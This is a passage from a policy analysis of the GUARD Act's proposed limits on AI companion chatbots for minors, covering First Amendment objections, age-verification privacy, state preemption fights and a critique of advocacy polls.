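Opponents of the bill doubt that it is constitutional. Shortly before the committee vote, the free-market think tank R Street published *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, which argues that courts have allowed blanket age checks only in narrow circumstances, such as for adult websites. It cites Andy Jung of TechFreedom, who says that the bill singles out speech by its content and that Congress has less restrictive ways to protect minors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, makes much the same case against the narrowed version in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*.

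Littlejohn and Hiner rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Texas pornography law. They call it a "ringing declaration" that age verification belongs online just as much as in the physical world, but the ruling was narrower. The Texas law covered sites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors, and the Court relied on states' established power to keep such material from children. Since minors have no right to see it, the age check burdened only adults, and the Court considered that burden modest enough to apply a less demanding test than it uses for most restrictions on the content of speech.

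The GUARD Act's rules on sexual content are close to that case, but its ban on companions is much further from it, because the ban would also block a chatbot that only played a loyal friend. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that the state could not create a new category of speech forbidden only to children. A judge could apply the same reasoning to simulated friendship.

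A better argument for supporters is that a chatbot's output isn't speech, a question the judge in Garcia's case left open. If courts agree, Congress can regulate companions much as it regulates other products. Otherwise, the government would probably have to prove that the ban is necessary to prevent serious harm, and nobody yet knows how often companions harm teenagers. Hawley seems to have anticipated a court challenge. His bill's findings call protecting children from companions a "compelling governmental interest", the wording of the courts' strictest test, and another clause would keep the rest of the law in force if judges struck down a part.

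### Privacy and parental choice

To keep minors out, a company has to check adults' ages too. EFF points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank, and it expects others to give up AI companions rather than link their conversations to their identity. Roll Call reported on the day of the vote that Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that companies would build "honeypots" of personal data for criminals to steal.

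Littlejohn and Hiner answer that digital age checks are now "cheap, easy, secure, and effective", but cite nothing to support this. The bill's data rules are a better answer, because they would limit the damage from a breach. Companies could collect only the data they needed to establish that a user was an adult or to comply with the law. They would have to encrypt it whenever they sent it, could not sell or share it, and could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. But EFF noted that under the original bill, repeated checks would force companies to either store people's documents or ask for them again, and the new version still requires repeated checks.

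ITIF adds that young people can easily get around many of the methods. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) proposes that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and that apps with age-restricted content be required to check for the mark. Adults would not have to show anyone a document. The mark would also partly solve Hayden's problem, since a company that received it could hardly deny knowing that the user was a minor. It would not protect children whose parents never turned it on, and children with inattentive parents may need protection most.

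The bill has no provision for parental consent, which is awkward for IFS because Toscano and Hayden themselves wanted federal agencies to ask whether AI projects strengthen or erode "the authority and rights of parents". A ban that parents cannot waive erodes that authority. ITIF objects that a single rule for all minors ignores the difference between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old. EFF gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. Toscano and Hayden could reply that romantic companions are predatory and that no parent should be able to approve one. That argument is persuasive for a sexual chatbot but much less so for the storyteller.

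Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz have proposed an alternative, the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Ambrose thinks the bill is flawed but rightly puts parents in charge. EFF opposes this bill too. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects on behalf of parents who would handle their children's chatbot use differently, so adding parental controls to the GUARD Act would probably not end EFF's opposition.

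### Useful tools and competition with China

R Street argues that supporters of a ban look only at a few terrible cases. It cites a Pew poll in which more teenagers said that chatbots had a positive effect on their lives than a negative one. ITIF says that companions can serve as tutors, coaches or therapists, and that most young people treat them as tools rather than mistaking them for friends. These are mostly claims about what chatbots could do for teenagers, and a teenager's own opinion of a chatbot is limited evidence of its effects. Still, these arguments are a reason to oppose a rule that would remove good and bad companions alike.

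The committee's changes address part of this objection. R Street was writing about the earlier text, while the new one would let a 15-year-old keep using a homework chatbot as long as it did not behave like a companion. Littlejohn and Hiner expect companies to respond by removing the human-like features that encourage emotional dependence. But with fines of up to $250,000 per violation and a definition that mentions "emotional disclosures", companies may find it cheapest to block minors entirely, as EFF predicts smaller developers will. Or a company could make its homework chatbot change the subject whenever a child confided in it, which would be bad for a suicidal child.

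For the same reason, companies care a lot about which chatbots the laws cover. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose chatbots could allow the romantic conversations that Meta's leaked rules permitted.

Littlejohn and Hiner attribute the argument that regulation would help China to Cruz and to technology lobbyists. EFF, R Street and ITIF do not use it in their attacks on the GUARD Act. Littlejohn and Hiner respond that AI companions themselves weaken the United States, because a generation dependent on them will be unfit to lead the world and because building them wastes scarce talent. They cite Meta, which spent $14.3 billion to bring in much of the team of Scale AI, an AI company, and accuse it of using such people to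 addict the young to false relationships. They would rather see American laboratories build industrial, military and scientific AI.

The point about children depends on long-term damage that researchers have not yet measured. The point about talent has a different weakness, because the GUARD Act would leave the adult market for companions open, so Meta could keep the same engineers on the same products for people over 18. But answering the claim that the bill would help China does not require proof that it would help America compete. People who make that claim have to explain how keeping 15-year-olds away from simulated girlfriends would slow American work on science or defence, and that is difficult to see.

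## Do voters agree, and should states be free to act?

The GUARD Act has not passed, so most U.S. rules written for companion chatbots are state laws. Congress could cancel them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, without setting any rules to replace them. IFS has argued against this since mid-2025 and has commissioned a series of polls to show that voters agree. Voters do oppose blocking state AI laws, but by smaller margins than the headlines suggest.

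### How Washington has tried to limit state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. A Senate version would have let states keep regulating AI, but those that did would have lost federal money for broadband and AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, by Michael Toscano and Grant Bailey, lists laws the moratorium would have blocked, including rules that AI companions must disclose that they are not human and bans on using AI to make child pornography. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

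That November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but this attempt failed too. President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a published framework.

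Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these executive measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that the administration has no power to override state law by itself. The order also left room for laws like those IFS wants, since it named child safety as a subject on which the federal government should not preempt the states (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026).

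According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, the White House offered in June 2026 to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a bill against unauthorised digital replicas if Congress blocked state AI laws. The offer is a harder test for IFS, which wants age verification but also wants states to remain free to go further.

The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which would have directly affected state chatbot laws. The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state protections for minors, so it would probably leave most state chatbot laws alone, at least where they protect children. In November 2026 Trahan proposed going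 further with "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and will take control in January.

### What IFS asked voters

IFS has published at least five polls on AI policy since June 2025. YouGov, the company behind its 2024 relationship survey, worked on at least four of them.

| Date | Sample | Question | Result |
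|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose a federal law "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure |
| September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Which Congress should put first: stopping state AI laws, or protecting children from AI | 90% chose protecting children |
| November 2025 | Voters | Support or oppose adding to "a military spending bill" a measure to block state AI regulation | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% not sure |
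| January 2026 | 6,200 voters | Whether "AI chatbots can be good friends and companions for children" | 48% disagree, 8% agree, 26% unsure |
| 7 May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | Support or oppose the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% support, 4% oppose, 14% neutral |

IFS calculates its headline ratios by dividing the larger side by the smaller. In November, 57% opposed preemption and 19% supported it, which gives 3 to 1. This leaves out the unsure voters, about a quarter of the sample. IFS could just as accurately have reported that a little over half of voters opposed preemption and the rest either favoured it or were unsure.

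Ratios also become unstable when one side is very small. The "20 to 1" for safety vetting in May compares 82% in favor with 4% opposed. If 5% had opposed vetting, the ratio would have been about 16 to 1, and if 3% had, about 27 to 1. A one-point difference is well within ordinary sampling error for a sample of 1,000. The finding that hardly anyone opposes vetting is solid, but White House vetting is a federal policy, so support for it does not show that people want states to act.

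The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* on the defence bill also overstates its result. Its summary claims "majorities across parties", but only 43% of Trump voters opposed the measure, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure. IFS concluded that voters "haven't moved" since June, though among those aged 18 to 34 the ratio of opposition to support had fallen from more than 7 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. The small number of young people in such samples or the changed question could explain the swing, and either is a reason not to rely much on the results for single age groups. The IFS press release for the poll, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), offers the full methodology "upon request".

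### Does the wording favour one answer?

The two questions on preemption are fairly neutral. Neither gives an argument for or against it, though "block" sounds negative and neither question mentions that a federal standard might replace the state laws. In the November question, some people may also have objected to putting AI policy in a military bill rather than to the policy itself.

The September question is much more slanted. As the Institute for Family Studies prints it, respondents were asked to choose between stopping states from making AI laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" and passing "guardrails to protect children" from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". The first option mentions only companies' interests and omits the arguments that supporters of preemption usually make to the public, about competition with China and the confusion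 of fifty sets of rules. Few people would choose industry growth over preventing child suicide. YouGov also offered no neutral answer, and only two of the 2,000 respondents said they didn't know, compared with about a quarter who chose "not sure" in the other two polls.

The two options are compatible, because Congress could pass protections for children and block state laws in the same bill. The White House proposed roughly that nine months later. The poll doesn't show whether the 90% who put children first would have accepted such a bill, so it cannot support the conclusion that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states". The June and November polls are better evidence for that.

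Other questions in the September survey were more directly about chatbots. About nine in ten respondents wanted to ban companies from deploying chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. Ninety per cent, including 88% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters, said families should be able to sue if an AI product "contributed to" harms such as suicide or addiction in their child. The same share wanted AI companies to have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do. These questions also had no neutral option and named some alarming harms, but the majorities are so large that most respondents would probably still agree if the wording were milder. The finding on lawsuits is useful to IFS because the GUARD Act gives parents no new right to sue.

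The January poll is the only one of the five that asked about chatbots as friends, which is what IFS most objects to. The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026), from the news site of the Christian advocacy group Family Research Council, reports that six times as many voters disagreed as agreed that chatbots can be good friends for children, though fewer than half of voters disagreed. (The published figures add up to 82%, and the article does not explain the rest.) Voters therefore seem nearly unanimous about sexual chatbots but much less settled about friendly ones, which a ban on companions for minors would also cover.

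The same poll found that Republican voters in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah broadly supported "holding AI companies liable for harms" and were less likely to back candidates who favour preemption. The Washington Stand gives no percentages for either finding, so readers can't judge how strong they are.

A poll by the free-speech group FIRE (2026) produced a different emphasis. It surveyed 1,000 Americans from 20 to 27 January and found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI. The same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating human expression made with AI. The shares who were "very" or "extremely" concerned were 41% and 35%, respectively. The poll also found that 92% thought it at least somewhat important to protect free speech when regulating AI.

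FIRE's wording also helps its cause. "At least somewhat" is a low bar, and few people will tell a pollster that free speech is unimportant. The results don't contradict IFS's, because FIRE asked about laws on what people create with AI, such as parodies of politicians, while IFS asked about products that companies offer to children. Someone could want Character.AI to face lawsuits and also worry about censorship. But FIRE's poll shows that support for regulating AI depends on what the regulation would restrict, and IFS never specified in its preemption questions which state laws Congress would block.

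### A patchwork or a consensus?

David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended preemption by saying that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions", and cited 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026. In *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), Jared Hayden tested this claim against 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, using public data from the National Conference of State Legislatures and MultiState. The count leaves out laws on self-driving vehicles, and one law can appear in several categories.

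Many of the 276 laws place no burden on AI companies. Hayden counts 43 budget laws, 85 on government use of AI or on committees to study it, and 82 on deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). Only 33 laws, or 12%, contained rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI, and they came from 12 states. Hayden is right that counting bills makes the burden look far larger than it is, since most bills never become law. In 2025 states enacted 136 of the 1,136 bills they considered, and 26 of the enacted laws directly regulated AI companies.

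Hayden counts ten chatbot laws in eight states. Other researchers get different totals because they define the subject differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts five states with chatbot-specific laws in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. Hayden also includes Texas, Illinois and Oregon, whose laws deal with AI more generally or with chatbots that pose as health professionals. Brennen counts only laws on companion chatbots and finds them in two states, California and New York.

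Hayden concludes that the laws express "a growing consensus among the American people" in favour of transparency, safety, accountability and human control over important decisions. This overstates the evidence. If 33 laws in 12 states are too few to make a patchwork, they are also too few to show a national consensus, since 38 states had passed nothing of the kind. Hayden concedes that legislation reflects lobbying as well as voters' wishes. Even states that agree on "accountability" can enforce it differently. New Hampshire lets its attorney general sue, while California lets injured people sue for themselves.

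Hayden also does not reject preemption altogether. He accepts that a federal standard could be useful and praises a proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let states give children and consumers stronger protection. Trahan's floor follows the same principle.

R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* makes the opposing case, describing a "chatbot patchwork" in which every state has its own definitions and compliance rules. It warns that notices meant to protect children could interrupt AI tools that help people with hearing or cognitive difficulties, and that constant pop-ups will annoy users as cookie banners do. It also objects that Nevada and Illinois have restricted AI mental health care during a shortage of human therapists. The article calls the patchwork costly but gives no figure. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), written by a law firm for companies that use chatbots, identifies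 statutory damages, class actions and closer attention from state attorneys general as possible sources of cost. IFS would count most of these as benefits, because it wants companies to face lawsuits when their products hurt children.

The laws passed in 2026 offer some evidence for each side. Brennen counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 at the same point in 2025. The number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29, so federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures. But legislation on companion chatbots increased. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills and enacted 14, in six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Most require warnings that the chatbot isn't human and deal with self-harm and sexual content involving minors. This is much better evidence of consensus than Hayden's data, which ended in 2025.

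State laws also differ. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that some states require a reminder every three hours for all users, while others require one every hour for minors. A company could obey both by reminding everyone every hour, though this would cause the annoyance R Street predicts. Age checks are harder to reconcile. Brennen finds that Republican-backed bills more often include strong age verification and parental oversight, so a company must either check ages everywhere or run different versions in different states. In September, California widened the gap with a law requiring companion chatbot companies to undergo outside child-safety audits (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

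These rules make compliance more expensive, especially for small companies, but none of them stops a company from obeying two states at once. A federal minimum would save companies little if states could still exceed it, while a single national rule would save them more but prevent any state from going further. Whether the savings justify that limit depends on how strong the national rule is, and Congress has not yet passed one.

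### The Alliance for a Better Future

IFS is also campaigning on the issue it polls about. In March 2026 it joined the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition of nine groups that promotes state and federal laws to protect minors from AI. IFS's *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026), which reposts the opening of a news story, names four other members: the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. The coalition's chair, Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass, defended the GUARD Act in a guest essay for IFS.

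The coalition planned to spend "at least eight figures" in 2026. That is at least $10 million, more than seven times IFS's revenue in 2023. The story presents the coalition as a response to technology investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which reportedly put $100 million into a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) to block state child-safety rules.

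The November elections gave the coalition a different set of lawmakers to persuade. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and that states may move faster than Congress. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidate. The coalition's best-known members are conservative, but Democratic voters are closer to IFS's position on preemption than Republican voters are. In IFS's November 2025 poll, 70% of Harris voters opposed blocking state AI laws through the defence bill.
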